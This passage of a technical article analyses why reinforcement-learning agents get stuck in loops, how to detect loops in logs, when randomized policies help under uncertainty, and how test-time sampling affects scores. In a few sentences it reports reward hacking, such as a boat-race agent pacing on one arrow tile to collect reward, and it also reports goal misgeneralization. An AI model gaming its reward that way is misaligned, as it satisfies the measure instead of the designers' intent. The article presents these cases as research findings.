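| 0.1 | 10 | over 99.9% | 1.06 | 2.2 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 87% | 1.29 | 3.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10% | 1.38 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1% | 1.39 | 9.2 |

The agent usually escapes in the second row and usually stays stuck in the third, yet KL is only 0.09 nats higher in the third. It can't rise much further, because its maximum for four actions is 1.39 nats. Averaging KL over many states would hide the difference.

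The gap between the logits is more useful here because it has no upper limit. With two possible actions, the average wait is exactly $1 + e^{\text{gap}}$ (where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms). If the logits are action values divided by a temperature, halving the temperature doubles the gap, which raises an average wait of 50 steps to 2,402.

These figures are optimistic, because one step off the loop may not be enough to escape it. If the most likely action on the next square leads back to the loop, the agent needs two unlikely moves in a row. If each has a probability of 0.02, the average wait is 2,550 steps, and the chance of escape within 100 steps is about 4%.

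The same arithmetic can show that a sharpness score comes from the wrong state. The *Rogue-Gym* agent that gave moving left 85% at the start of a new dungeon later got stuck in a passage, and averaged a score of 0.6 over ten trials. If it had sampled its moves in the passage with the same 85% on its preferred move, it would have tried something else about once every seven steps. Either its preferences there were much sharper, or leaving took several unlikely moves in a row. An analyst would need the action probabilities from the passage to tell which.

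When a log shows a loop, the analyst can add up the probabilities of the moves that leave the loop from each square. If these sums are $e_1, \dots, e_m$, the chance of leaving during one lap is $1-\prod_i (1-e_i)$. This chance is zero for a greedy agent, so the gaps between its action values for staying in the loop and leaving it are more informative. A tiny gap means the greedy rule is causing the loop, while a large one means the network's estimates strongly favor going round again.

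### Finding loops in a log

The simplest method is to store every state the agent visits and check for repeats. In a deterministic environment, the first repeat proves that a greedy agent without memory is stuck in a loop. Other agents can revisit a state without being stuck. For example, an agent that samples its actions can step back once and then continue.

*TIDE* (2026), a set of diagnostics for language-model agents, defines a loop in a way that also works in games. A *cycle* is a sequence of actions that returns the agent to an earlier state without repeating any other state in between, or a single action that changes nothing. A cycle becomes a loop only when the agent immediately repeats it. The *loop ratio* is the share of all actions spent on these repeats. If an agent makes six useful moves and then spends 94 going back and forth between two squares, the first two of those 94 moves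 don't count as a repeat, so the loop ratio is 0.92.

The analyst has to decide what counts as the same state. In Amidar, the enemies keep moving, so the full state rarely repeats even if the player stands still. A check for repeated game states could therefore miss the agent that Witty and colleagues saw standing still, but a check on the player's position would catch it. Howard recommends keeping a short list of recent positions, flagging any pattern of two or three positions that persists, and measuring progress towards the goal.

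In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) used simple thresholds to identify loops in PPO agents playing the opening of the video game Pokémon Red. They counted an episode as a loop episode if the agent visited one position more than ten times, or if a detector found a repetitive pattern in the last 20 actions more than 20 times. Of 1,000 episodes, 41.2% met at least one of these criteria. The figure fell to 4.7% after they added penalties for revisiting positions and repeating actions.

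Part of that drop is expected, because the penalties target the same behavior that the rule counts. The paper doesn't report how often the agents completed their tasks without the penalties, so it is unclear how much the change helped. It does report that the entropy of the agents' overall action counts rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits after related penalties for repeatedly pressing the same button. The 1.21 figure is inconsistent with the action shares given for the earlier agents. Those shares, 32.1% for one button, 28.4% for doing nothing and 27.2% for movement, imply at least 1.9 bits.

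Thresholds also have to suit the environment. An agent looping between two squares in Charniak's maze would visit each about 50 times in 100 moves, well above the limit of ten. An agent looping through 20 squares would visit each only about five times, so the position rule would miss the loop.

Repeated actions are weaker evidence of a loop than repeated states. An agent that presses right 20 times may be moving down a long corridor or stuck against a wall, so a rule that flags repeated actions should also require that the state has stopped changing.

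Timeouts should be counted separately from other failures. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test in which the agent learns to cross a bridge over lava and then faces a version with the bridge one square higher or lower. Two standard agents, Rainbow (an improved DQN) and A2C, averaged returns of −72.5 and −78.5. Some ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. These failures need different remedies, but a single average can't distinguish them. A useful log records whether each episode succeeded, ended wrongly, timed out in a loop or timed out without looping.

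### Repetition with a purpose

Some agents repeat themselves because it helps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that pushes boxes onto targets and whose network has a memory. The agent often moved in circles before touching any box, even though it lost 0.1 points with every step. Most of these cycles began in the first five steps.

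The researchers tested whether the cycles gave the network time to plan. When they showed it the same picture for six steps without carrying out its moves, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced individual cycles with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also used a simple model to read the planned box movements from the network's activations. The plan improved by 0.96 points of accuracy per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 at other times.

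This test works for any agent with a memory. If extra thinking time removes the repetition and the agent goes on to succeed, the repetition was useful waiting. An agent without memory can't use the extra time, because the same input always gives the same output. Waiting might still help it if something in the environment is about to change, such as an enemy moving out of the way.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* also describes a Rainbow agent that waited for its own random moves. In one room, the agent had to pick one of two boxes while an opponent tried to put the reward in the other. It learned to push upwards against a wall until epsilon-greedy exploration moved it left or right, which made its choice unpredictable. This worked while $\epsilon$ was large. By the end of training $\epsilon$ was only 0.01, and with four possible moves, a random step to the left or right would occur about once in 200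 steps.

**An agent may also repeat itself because repetition earns reward.** In the boat race from the same paper, the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The designers wanted it to sail round the track, but stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns just as much, and both Rainbow and A2C learned to do this. The agent's value estimates may be accurate in such a loop. The reward log shows the score rising as the agent repeats itself, whereas in an overconfident loop the score stays flat however high the estimates are.

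Mudireddy and Patibandla found early Pokémon agents pacing between two tiles because every movement earned a small reward. Since some loops had this cause, the percentage of episodes with loops (41.2%) is not a measure of overconfidence.

Random wandering can also produce many repeat visits, so visit counts alone aren't enough to identify a loop. A better check is how often the agent takes the same action when it returns to a state. A greedy agent without memory always repeats its action. An agent that chooses one action with 98% probability and another with 2% repeats its action 96% of the time, while one that chooses uniformly among four actions repeats it only 25% of the time. Rerunning the episode with a different random seed also helps, since a wandering agent will take a different path and a strongly looping one will usually end up in the same place.

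### When a wrong move can't be undone

In Charniak's maze, every move except the last can be reversed. In other environments, the same overconfidence leads to a wrong ending.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained DQNs on small five-by-five grids with one goal square and one lava square. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for stepping into the lava, and an episode that lasted 50 steps ended with no reward. The researchers treated these timeouts as acceptable failures and counted lava deaths separately. On new grids, failing agents often ended up in the lava, even after training on 1,000 grids. The agents chose actions greedily, as Charniak's Q-learner did, but the important difference was that the lava square could end the episode.

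In CoinRun, a platform game that Kenton and colleagues also used, the agent can commit itself to failure earlier. Once it has jumped towards the lava, nothing it does in the air can save it. A check for repeated states would miss this failure because the agent dies before it can repeat a state.

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal competently, and a low loop ratio would not reveal the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. It learned to go to the corner, not to the cheese. In another test, an agent faced a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding trials where the line was in the way, it went for the gem 89% of the time and only occasionally got stuck in a corner.

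In Sokoban, one bad push can make a level unsolvable, and Taufeeque and colleagues report that their agent then moves in cycles until the time limit. Breaking the loop would not help, because the level can no longer be solved. The analyst therefore needs to check whether the goal was still reachable when the loop began.

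## Why random choices can be best in an unfamiliar environment

In Charniak's maze experiment, moving uniformly at random would have worked better than either trained agent. Ghosh and colleagues trained a PPO agent on only 50 levels of a maze video game, and it ended up performing worse on new levels than the random policy it had started from.

A fully informed agent never needs to choose at random, but an agent trained on a few levels knows the environment's rules only partly. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this ignorance turns a fully visible task into a partly hidden one, where the best policy may need memory or randomness.

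### The image-guessing experiment

Ghosh and colleagues built a game from FashionMNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees one picture per episode and guesses its label. A right guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again on the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total.

The researchers trained a DQN on 10,000 pictures. They gave it a record of every possible guess for every training picture at the start, so poor exploration can't explain its later mistakes. On a new picture, the DQN either guessed right the first time or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out, because its only input was the picture, which never changed.

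They compared it with two variants:

- **Random after an error.** The agent makes the DQN's first guess. If that is wrong, it picks uniformly from all ten labels at every later step, including the label that has just failed.
- **Elimination.** A separately trained classifier ranks the labels by probability, and the agent tries them in that order without repeating any.

All three agents did equally well on the training pictures, but both variants beat the DQN on new ones. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how large the difference is. After a wrong first guess, the DQN makes 20 wrong guesses in total, while the random variant averages 8.8. Elimination averages 5, even if the classifier ranks the remaining labels no better than chance. If the first guess is right 90% of the time, the averages over all pictures are 2.0 for the DQN, 0.88 for the random variant and 0.5 for elimination.

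The random variant always makes the same first guess as the DQN, so any gain must come from what it does after an error. This makes it a better comparison than the elimination agent, which uses a different network that may also make better first guesses.

Ordinary training gives the agent no reason to learn either variant. Once its first guess is right on every training picture, its behavior after a wrong guess no longer affects its reward.

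Both variants also have some memory, since they must track whether they have already guessed. The experiment therefore shows that repeating a failed guess hurts performance, but it doesn't show how an agent without memory should choose.

### The epistemic POMDP

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a problem in which the agent sees the full state. In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, it sees only part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues define the *epistemic POMDP* as follows:

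1. A prior distribution $P(M)$ gives the probability of each environment $M$ that the agent might face.
2. Training provides evidence $D$, which turns the prior into a posterior distribution $P(M|D)$. Several environments usually remain possible.
3. Each test episode begins with a random draw of one environment from the posterior. That environment stays fixed until the episode ends.
4. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, but the agent sees only the ordinary state $s$.
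5. The drawn environment determines what each action does and what reward it earns.

A policy's expected return in this POMDP is exactly its expected return at test time, given the training evidence:

$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M|D)}\bigl[J_M(\pi)\bigr]$$

The best policy in the epistemic POMDP therefore performs best at test time, on average over the environments that remain possible after training.

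In the guessing game, each possible environment is a picture-labeling rule that agrees with all the training labels. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022), a thesis by one of the researchers, explains that the agent sees the whole picture and only the labeling rule is hidden. Similarly, a maze agent whose training fits both "go to the star" and "go to the top left corner" can see a star in a new place but can't see which rule earns the reward.

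If one policy is optimal in every remaining environment, the agent can follow it and ignore the hidden part. But a policy that is optimal in almost all of them can still do badly on average. Suppose two environments remain, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. "Switch" earns 1 point per step in the first and loses 199 points per step in the second, while "stay" always earns 0. Always switching is optimal with a probability of 99%, but it loses 1 point per step on average. Choosing uniformly at random loses only half as much. Always staying loses nothing, though, so this example supports caution rather than randomness.

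The best policy can even avoid every action that would be optimal if the agent knew its environment. Suppose there are two switches and two equally likely environments. In each environment, one switch earns 1 point per step and the other loses 2, but the switches trade roles between environments. Using either switch therefore loses 0.5 points per step on average, so an agent without memory should stay put and earn 0. An agent that remembers its rewards should try one switch and then keep using whichever is right. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its average return is 8.5, compared with 0 for staying put.

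The robot zookeeper can also take the safer option of looking through the windows of the enclosures, which finds the otters in 95% of zoos. The map works better in the training zoos, where the robot has learned to read every map. In new zoos, looking through the windows works better if the robot reads fewer than 95% of the maps correctly. Looking first gathers information without any randomness.

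### The square-root rule

Let $p_y$ be the probability, given the training evidence, that label $y$ is correct. An agent with memory does best by trying the labels from most to least likely. Repeating a failed label wastes a guess, and if a less likely label comes just before a more likely one, swapping them lowers the average number of wrong guesses by the difference between their probabilities.

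An agent without memory can't do this. It sees the same picture at every step, so it has to use the same probabilities $\pi_y$ each time. If $y$ is the correct label, the average number of guesses up to and including the right one is $1/\pi_y$. The average number of wrong guesses is therefore

$$W(\pi) = \sum_y \frac{p_y}{\pi_y} - 1$$

To minimize this while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative for each label to zero:

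$$-\frac{p_y}{\pi_y^2} + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_y = \frac{\sqrt{p_y}}{\sum_{y'}\sqrt{p_{y'}}}$$

The best memoryless agent therefore chooses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. This derivation assumes no discounting and no limit on the number of guesses.

Suppose a picture is a T-shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. The square roots of these probabilities are in the ratio 2:1, so the agent should guess "T-shirt" with probability 2/3.

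| Way of guessing | Chance of guessing "T-shirt" | Wrong guesses if it is a T-shirt | Wrong guesses if it is a coat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Never stops | Infinite |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Probability matching | 0.80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Square-root rule | 0.67 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Greedy once, then uniform (needs memory) | 1, then 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Elimination (needs memory) | 1, then 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

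Greedy guessing never ends in 20% of episodes. With the experiment's limit of 20 guesses, it would average 4 wrong ones.

Probability matching, which means choosing each label as often as it is likely to be right, does no better on average than choosing uniformly at random, regardless of the number of labels. With ten labels, both methods average nine wrong guesses before the right one, however strongly the evidence favors one label. Matching saves time when the favorite is right, but it rarely tries the unlikely labels, so on average it loses as much time when one of them is right.

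Over many pictures like this one, probability matching looks perfectly calibrated on the tests described earlier, because it gives its top action a probability of 0.80 and that action is right 80% of the time. The square-root rule looks underconfident, because it gives its top action a probability of 0.67 with the same 80% accuracy, yet it makes fewer wrong guesses. If an agent has no memory and gets several tries, its policy should be less sharp than its beliefs.

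Information theorists reached the same rule independently. *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) credits Sundaresan with showing that the smallest possible average number of guesses, including the right one, is $e^{H_{1/2}(p)}$. $H_{1/2}$ is the *Rényi entropy* of order one half, a variant of ordinary entropy that gives more weight to unlikely outcomes. This average equals $\bigl(\sum_y \sqrt{p_y}\bigr)^2$, which is 1.8 in the T-shirt example, made up of 0.8 wrong guesses and one right one.

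### The beliefs implied by a softmax policy

An entropy bonus can unintentionally produce a square-root rule. Ghosh and colleagues, building on work by Eysenbach and Levine, consider a one-step task in which action $k$ earns reward $r_k$. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{r_k}$. This policy is also the best memoryless policy for a guessing game in which answer $k$ is correct with probability proportional to $e^{2r_k}$.

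An analyst can use this to work out what beliefs would justify a given policy in a guessing game, by squaring the action probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. For example, if an agent puts 98% on one action and 2% on another, the squares are 0.9604 and 0.0004, so the policy would be the best memoryless choice for an agent that was 99.96% sure of the first action.

However, an entropy bonus does not account for how much experience the agent has with a state, so these implied beliefs may not reflect what the agent learned in training.

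### Why randomness has to be in the right place

The tree-shaped environment mentioned earlier shows what goes wrong when an agent is random everywhere. The agent starts at the top and goes left or right at each level. The goal is at the far left of the bottom row in one version and at the far right in the other, and both versions fit the training evidence equally well. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode. Any other place on the bottom row earns nothing and sends the agent back to the top.

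A memoryless agent needs randomness only at the first fork. If it goes left there, it can see that it is in the left half of the tree and keep going left. The same works on the right. If the first choice was wrong, it returns to the top and chooses again. The table gives the returns for a tree with 50 forks on each descent and a discount factor of 0.999, calculated with the formulas from Ghosh and colleagues.

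| Policy | Chance of reaching the goal on one descent | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 100% in one version, 0% in the other | 0.48 |
| Random at the first fork only | 50% | 0.91 |
| Left first, then right (needs memory) | 50% on the first descent, 100% on the second | 0.93 |
| Random at the first fork, 10% chance of a wrong turn at each later fork | 0.3% | 0.05 |
| Uniformly random everywhere | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

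As the discount factor approaches 1, the return of the best deterministic memoryless policy approaches one half, while that of the policy that is random only at the first fork approaches 1. Memory adds little here because a wrong first choice wastes only one descent.

A small amount of randomness at every fork does far more harm. An agent that takes a wrong turn at one in ten forks after the first needs about 350 descents on average to reach the goal, and it earns a much lower return than the agent that always goes left.

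Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a general result. If a policy's entropy is above some fixed level in every state, there is a number $\beta > 0$ such that no action ever has a probability above $1-\beta$. In a tree with $n$ forks, the chance of reaching the goal on one descent is then at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\beta)^{n-1}$$

In deep trees, the share of the best memoryless policy's improvement over uniformly random choice that an everywhere-random policy can achieve shrinks roughly as $(1-\beta)^{n-1}$. This share can be arbitrarily close to zero, and in this sense an everywhere-random policy can do arbitrarily badly. The best policy's return also falls as the tree gets deeper, because the reward comes later.

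Epsilon-greedy action selection with a fixed $\epsilon$ meets the proof's condition because it leaves some randomness in every state. An entropy bonus does not guarantee a minimum entropy, so the proof covers an agent trained with a bonus only if the agent still has some randomness in every state.

Rahme concludes that an agent's randomness should reflect its uncertainty about its decisions. In a maze, for example, it might act deterministically when the layout resembles the training mazes and explore at random when it doesn't. In the tree, a memoryless agent at a lower fork still doesn't know which version it is in, but it has no reason to choose at random there. In the left half, going left is correct in one version, and neither direction can reach the goal in the other. The case for choosing at random therefore depends on whether the possible environments call for different actions in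 the current state.

### The older result behind the argument

The idea that randomness can make up for missing information long predates the epistemic POMDP. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes an environment with two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses $R$ and leaves the agent where it is. The action that earns $R$ in one state loses $R$ in the other.

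An agent that always takes the same action earns $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ at every step. An agent that chooses between the actions with equal probability averages 0 per step. One that alternates between them loses $R$ at most once and then earns $R$ at every step. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the best deterministic memoryless policy has a return of at most −8, the random policy has an expected return of 0, and alternating has a return of at least 8. An agent that could see the state would get 10.

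Singh and colleagues conclude that the best random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one, since the gap grows without limit as $R$ increases. But an agent that can remember its last action can alternate, which beats the random policy by just as much. The example also depends on hiding the reward from the agent. *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal*, an online discussion of the same problem, points out that an agent that saw its rewards could work out which state it was in.

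Kaelbling (1996) describes an agent looking for a printer. Every deterministic memoryless policy takes an infinite number of steps on average to find it, as greedy choice does in the guessing game. The best probabilities for choosing between actions can be uneven. In an example with three indistinguishable states, *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) finds that the best fixed policy takes one of the two actions with a probability of about 0.39.

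According to *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015), every POMDP has an optimal memoryless policy with only a limited amount of randomness. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that an agent never needs to choose at random when its observation could come from only one hidden state. An agent can sometimes do without randomness even when its observation could come from several hidden states, as at the lower forks of the tree, where the observation fits both versions.

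Examples like these show that randomness can help, but not that it usually does. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) reviews the evidence and notes that several studies found an advantage for random policies, but that experiments by Cohen and Parmentier (2023) cast doubt on how general it is. In those experiments, a method for computing memoryless policies came within 20% of the best possible value on 60% of a large set of POMDPs.

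The best policy for a POMDP generally depends on the whole history of observations and actions, and it can be deterministic given that history. Van Zuijlen and Antunes also cite a proof that deterministic policies using a long enough stretch of recent history can come arbitrarily close to the best. They focus on deterministic policies, partly because predictable behavior matters where safety is at stake. The usual argument for doing without memory is that the memory-based alternatives are "notoriously expensive", as Williams and Singh put it in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*.

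### When the assumptions fail

The argument for the square-root rule assumes that the agent's beliefs are right, that it gets several tries, and that the episode ends when it succeeds. Elimination also requires the agent to find out when a guess has failed.

**Wrong beliefs can make the square-root rule worse than uniform guessing.** Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.8 for "T-shirt", but an overconfident agent believes it is 0.9999. Under the rule, the agent guesses "coat" only about once in 100 tries and averages 20 wrong guesses, compared with 1.0 for uniform guessing. Elimination still averages 0.2 because it depends only on how the agent ranks the labels. Even with the ranking reversed, it would average only 0.8.

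An agent following the square-root rule will never guess the true answer if it gives that answer zero probability. In the epistemic POMDP, this happens if the prior leaves out the real environment. Exact posteriors are also infeasible to compute in most interesting problems, so Ghosh and colleagues' LEEP algorithm uses a small group of policies as an approximation.

Charniak's REINFORCE agents sampled actions from a learned policy whose probabilities still reflected the old star positions, so the randomness in their choices wasn't a response to not knowing the new ones.

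**With only one try, the agent should be greedy.** Greedy guessing is then right 80% of the time, probability matching 68%, the square-root rule 60% and uniform guessing 50%. Discounting has a similar effect because it makes later successes worth less. In the T-shirt example, extending the derivation to other discount factors gives the best memoryless probability of guessing "coat" as

$$\pi_{\text{coat}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{2\gamma-1}{3\gamma}\right)$$

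This is one third when $\gamma = 1$ and about 0.30 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 or less, the agent should always guess "T-shirt".

A fatal mistake also prevents the agent from trying again. In the lava grids of Kenton and colleagues, a random step could end the episode, whereas a wrong choice in the guessing game or the tree only wastes time.

**The agent also needs a way to benefit from a late success.** Suppose the game always lasts 20 rounds, each right guess earns 1 point, and the agent never learns whether a guess was right. Greedy guessing averages 16 points and the square-root rule averages 12. Memory doesn't help, because the agent gets no feedback to remember. If it could see its score after each round, it could switch labels after one failure and average 19.8.

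Ghosh and colleagues note that an agent that runs into a wall in a maze can learn from the next observation that its move didn't work. But an agent without memory sees the same square again and can't connect this to the move it just made.

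## Adding randomness at test time

A tester can make a trained agent act more randomly without retraining it, by changing only the rule that turns the network's outputs into actions. The table shows four simple rules.

| Rule | What it changes | What it needs | What to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the learned policy | Every state where the policy is not fully sharp | Learned action probabilities | Nothing |
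| Sample at another temperature | The same states, more or less strongly | Logits or action values | The temperature $T$ |
| Epsilon-greedy | Every state equally | A list of legal actions | $\epsilon$ |
| Random only when stuck | States where the agent seems stuck | Memory and a definition of "stuck" | When to start and how many random moves to make |

For an agent with learned probabilities, changing the temperature means raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

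$$\pi_T(a|s) = \frac{\pi(a|s)^{1/T}}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is ordinary sampling. A 98 to 2 split between two actions becomes 87.5 to 12.5 at $T = 2$ and 99.96 to 0.04 at $T = 0.5$. A low temperature therefore leaves noticeable randomness only between nearly tied actions. A high temperature also makes the agent more likely to take actions it learned to avoid for good reason.

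With epsilon-greedy choice, a random step is as likely to pick a disastrous action as a slightly worse one.

### Sampled and greedy play on new levels

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested the same PPO networks with greedy and with sampled actions on ProcGen, a set of video games that generate levels from random seeds. For each of eight games, Keshari trained six networks on 200 levels and tested them on 100 others. The table shows their average scores on the new levels, next to those of a uniformly random player.

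| Game | Random player | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

Sampling did better in Miner, CoinRun and Heist, and greedy choice did better in BossFight and FruitBot. The differences in the other three games were within the noise.

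Each Heist level gives a reward of either 0 or 10, so the average reward can be converted to the share of levels solved. On new levels, the greedy agents solved about 5%, the sampling agents about 29%, and the random player about 32%. Since the random player did about as well as the sampling agents, the improvement from sampling isn't evidence of a hidden skill.

Greedy choice also did badly on the training levels, averaging 1.21 in Miner compared with 7.48 for sampling, so unfamiliar levels can't be the whole explanation. PPO trains the sampled policy, and these policies were still far from sharp after a fairly short run of 8 million training steps. Their average entropy was between 66% and 95% of the maximum, although a third to two thirds of that entropy came from buttons with identical effects.

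Keshari suggests that greedy agents may get stuck repeating a failing course of action, which random play would eventually break, but did not count these loops. Keshari did test whether greedy agents pick the wrong move because the best move's probability is split between duplicate buttons. Adding up the duplicates' probabilities before choosing did not significantly improve the score in any game, though the check was loose because some buttons are duplicates only in certain states.

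Most published ProcGen results for policy-gradient agents probably come from agents that sampled their actions. Keshari examined the code behind twelve ProcGen projects. Eleven tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents. Nine of the eleven did so without explicitly specifying in the evaluation code how actions should be chosen.

### Temperature in Atari games

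In *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, Jang, Yang and Choi (2025) trained five PPO agents on each of eight Atari games. They tested every agent with eleven rules for choosing actions, running 100 episodes per rule. The table shows the average scores for greedy choice and four of the temperatures.

| Game | Greedy | $T = 0.1$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 984 | 1,106 | 1,056 | 733 |
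| Boxing | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 90.8 |
| Breakout | 154 | 198 | 242 | 205 | 96 |
| Enduro | 775 | 787 | 780 | 678 | 407 |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| KungFuMaster | 22,803 | 31,318 | 19,290 | 13,740 | 8,113 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| Qbert | 3,894 | 3,778 | 3,440 | 2,405 | 844 |

Greedy choice had the highest average score in Boxing, Pong and Qbert, and a mildly random rule had the highest in the other five games. The largest gain was 57%, in Breakout. No single temperature improved the score in every game. Ordinary sampling scored higher than greedy choice in three games and lower in five, and a temperature of 2 lowered the score in all eight.

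The paper recommends starting with greedy choice or a low temperature and picking the final setting on held-out seeds. This is sensible, but the paper itself picks the best of eleven rules on the same episodes it uses to report their scores. This matters most for small gains. In Enduro, the winning margin of 12 points is about one standard error, even if all 500 episodes per rule count as independent. The gains in Breakout and KungFuMaster are much larger than one standard error.

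The abstract gives a misleading figure for Pong, reporting that more randomness raised the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) from 0.00 to 2.90. The 2.90 comes from an unusual rule that discards two actions and spreads probability roughly in line with the remaining logits. The average score under this rule was only 2.8, and dividing by a mean that close to zero inflates the coefficient. At a temperature of 2, the coefficient was 0.38. In Breakout, a temperature of 0.5 made scores more consistent, lowering the coefficient from 0.96 to 0.59.

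Jang, Yang and Choi also argue that randomness does harm because the agents' value estimates are too optimistic about unlikely actions. As evidence, they report that after such actions, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state was often lower than the value of the current state. But accurate estimates would produce the same pattern. In the earlier maze example, moving down instead of up lowers the expected return by 0.11 even when every estimate is exact. Also, a PPO agent doesn't use its value estimates to choose actions at test time, so the estimates can't directly cause the lower scores.

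The paper suggests that randomness helps in games like Breakout by getting the agent out of repetitive loops, but it did not count loops either. It also tested the agents on the games they had trained on, so it offers little guidance for unfamiliar environments.

### Noise as a test of memorization

Early tests of DQN on Atari games used an $\epsilon$ of about 0.05 to keep the agent from getting stuck in loops, according to Jang, Yang and Choi. Many researchers later switched to fully greedy tests.

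Atari researchers had another reason to add noise. As Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, explain, the original console had no source of randomness, and the standard test software starts each game in the same state. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorizing a sequence of button presses. Besides epsilon, researchers have used two main kinds of noise to prevent this:

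- With *random starts*, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, or takes over partway through a human player's game.
- With *sticky actions*, the environment sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action, typically with a probability of 0.25.

Machado and colleagues recommend sticky actions, and *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, turns them on by default. In the framework's tests on DQN and Rainbow, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but Rainbow still scored higher than DQN.

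Neither method reliably gets an agent out of a loop. Sticky actions can carry a pacing agent one square too far, which may break the pattern, but if the agent is pushing against a wall, repeating the action just pushes it against the wall again. A random start only changes where the episode begins.

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) tested whether such noise can expose memorization. Their agents collected objects in small mazes, where the highest possible score was 2.1 and agents lost 1 point if they ran out of time after 200 steps. In the simplest mazes, the best convolutional agents trained on ten levels scored 2.1 on those levels and about −0.1 on new ones. Of those trained on 10,000 levels, the best scored 2.1 on both training and new levels.

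The researchers then tested the agents on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starts or both. The agents that had memorized their mazes still scored well. No amount of stickiness clearly separated the agents trained on ten levels from those trained on 10,000.

In a stricter version, each object in a training maze had a 50% chance of a reversed reward, so nothing an agent learned about which objects to collect could help in a new maze. Agents trained on up to 1,000 of these mazes still scored at least 2.0 on them, and sticky actions and random starts again did not reveal the memorization.

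Adding noise exposes an algorithm that replays button presses without looking at the screen. One such algorithm, Brute, had outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. A neural network responds to the screen, so it can also memorize good moves for squares near its usual route. In one replay, a sticky action sent an agent up instead of right, and it moved back down and tried again. The same agent made no progress when it started from a distant square in the same maze.

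Sampling didn't stop this agent from failing in a new maze. In an example that the researchers chose as representative, it picked up one object worth 1 point and then stayed in the same corner until time ran out. It lost 0.01 points each time it tried to walk into a wall, and its total fell from 1.00 to 0.52 before the timeout penalty, which implies 48 such attempts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use separate training and test levels even when the environment is noisy.

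### What a random step can cost

Suppose one of four actions is fatal at every step, and the agent's top action is always safe. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the chance of dying on any given step is $0.05/4$, or 1.25%. The chance of surviving 100 steps is therefore

$$(1 - 0.0125)^{100} \approx 0.28$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, it is about 0.98. The same arithmetic applies when one of the four actions lets the agent escape a loop instead of killing it.

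| $\epsilon$ | Survives 100 steps if one action in four is fatal | Escapes within 100 steps if one action in four leads out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 2% |

In this example, any $\epsilon$ small enough to keep the agent safe is also too small to get it out of its loops. If every step offers both a fatal action and a way out, the agent is equally likely to take either one first, whatever the value of $\epsilon$.

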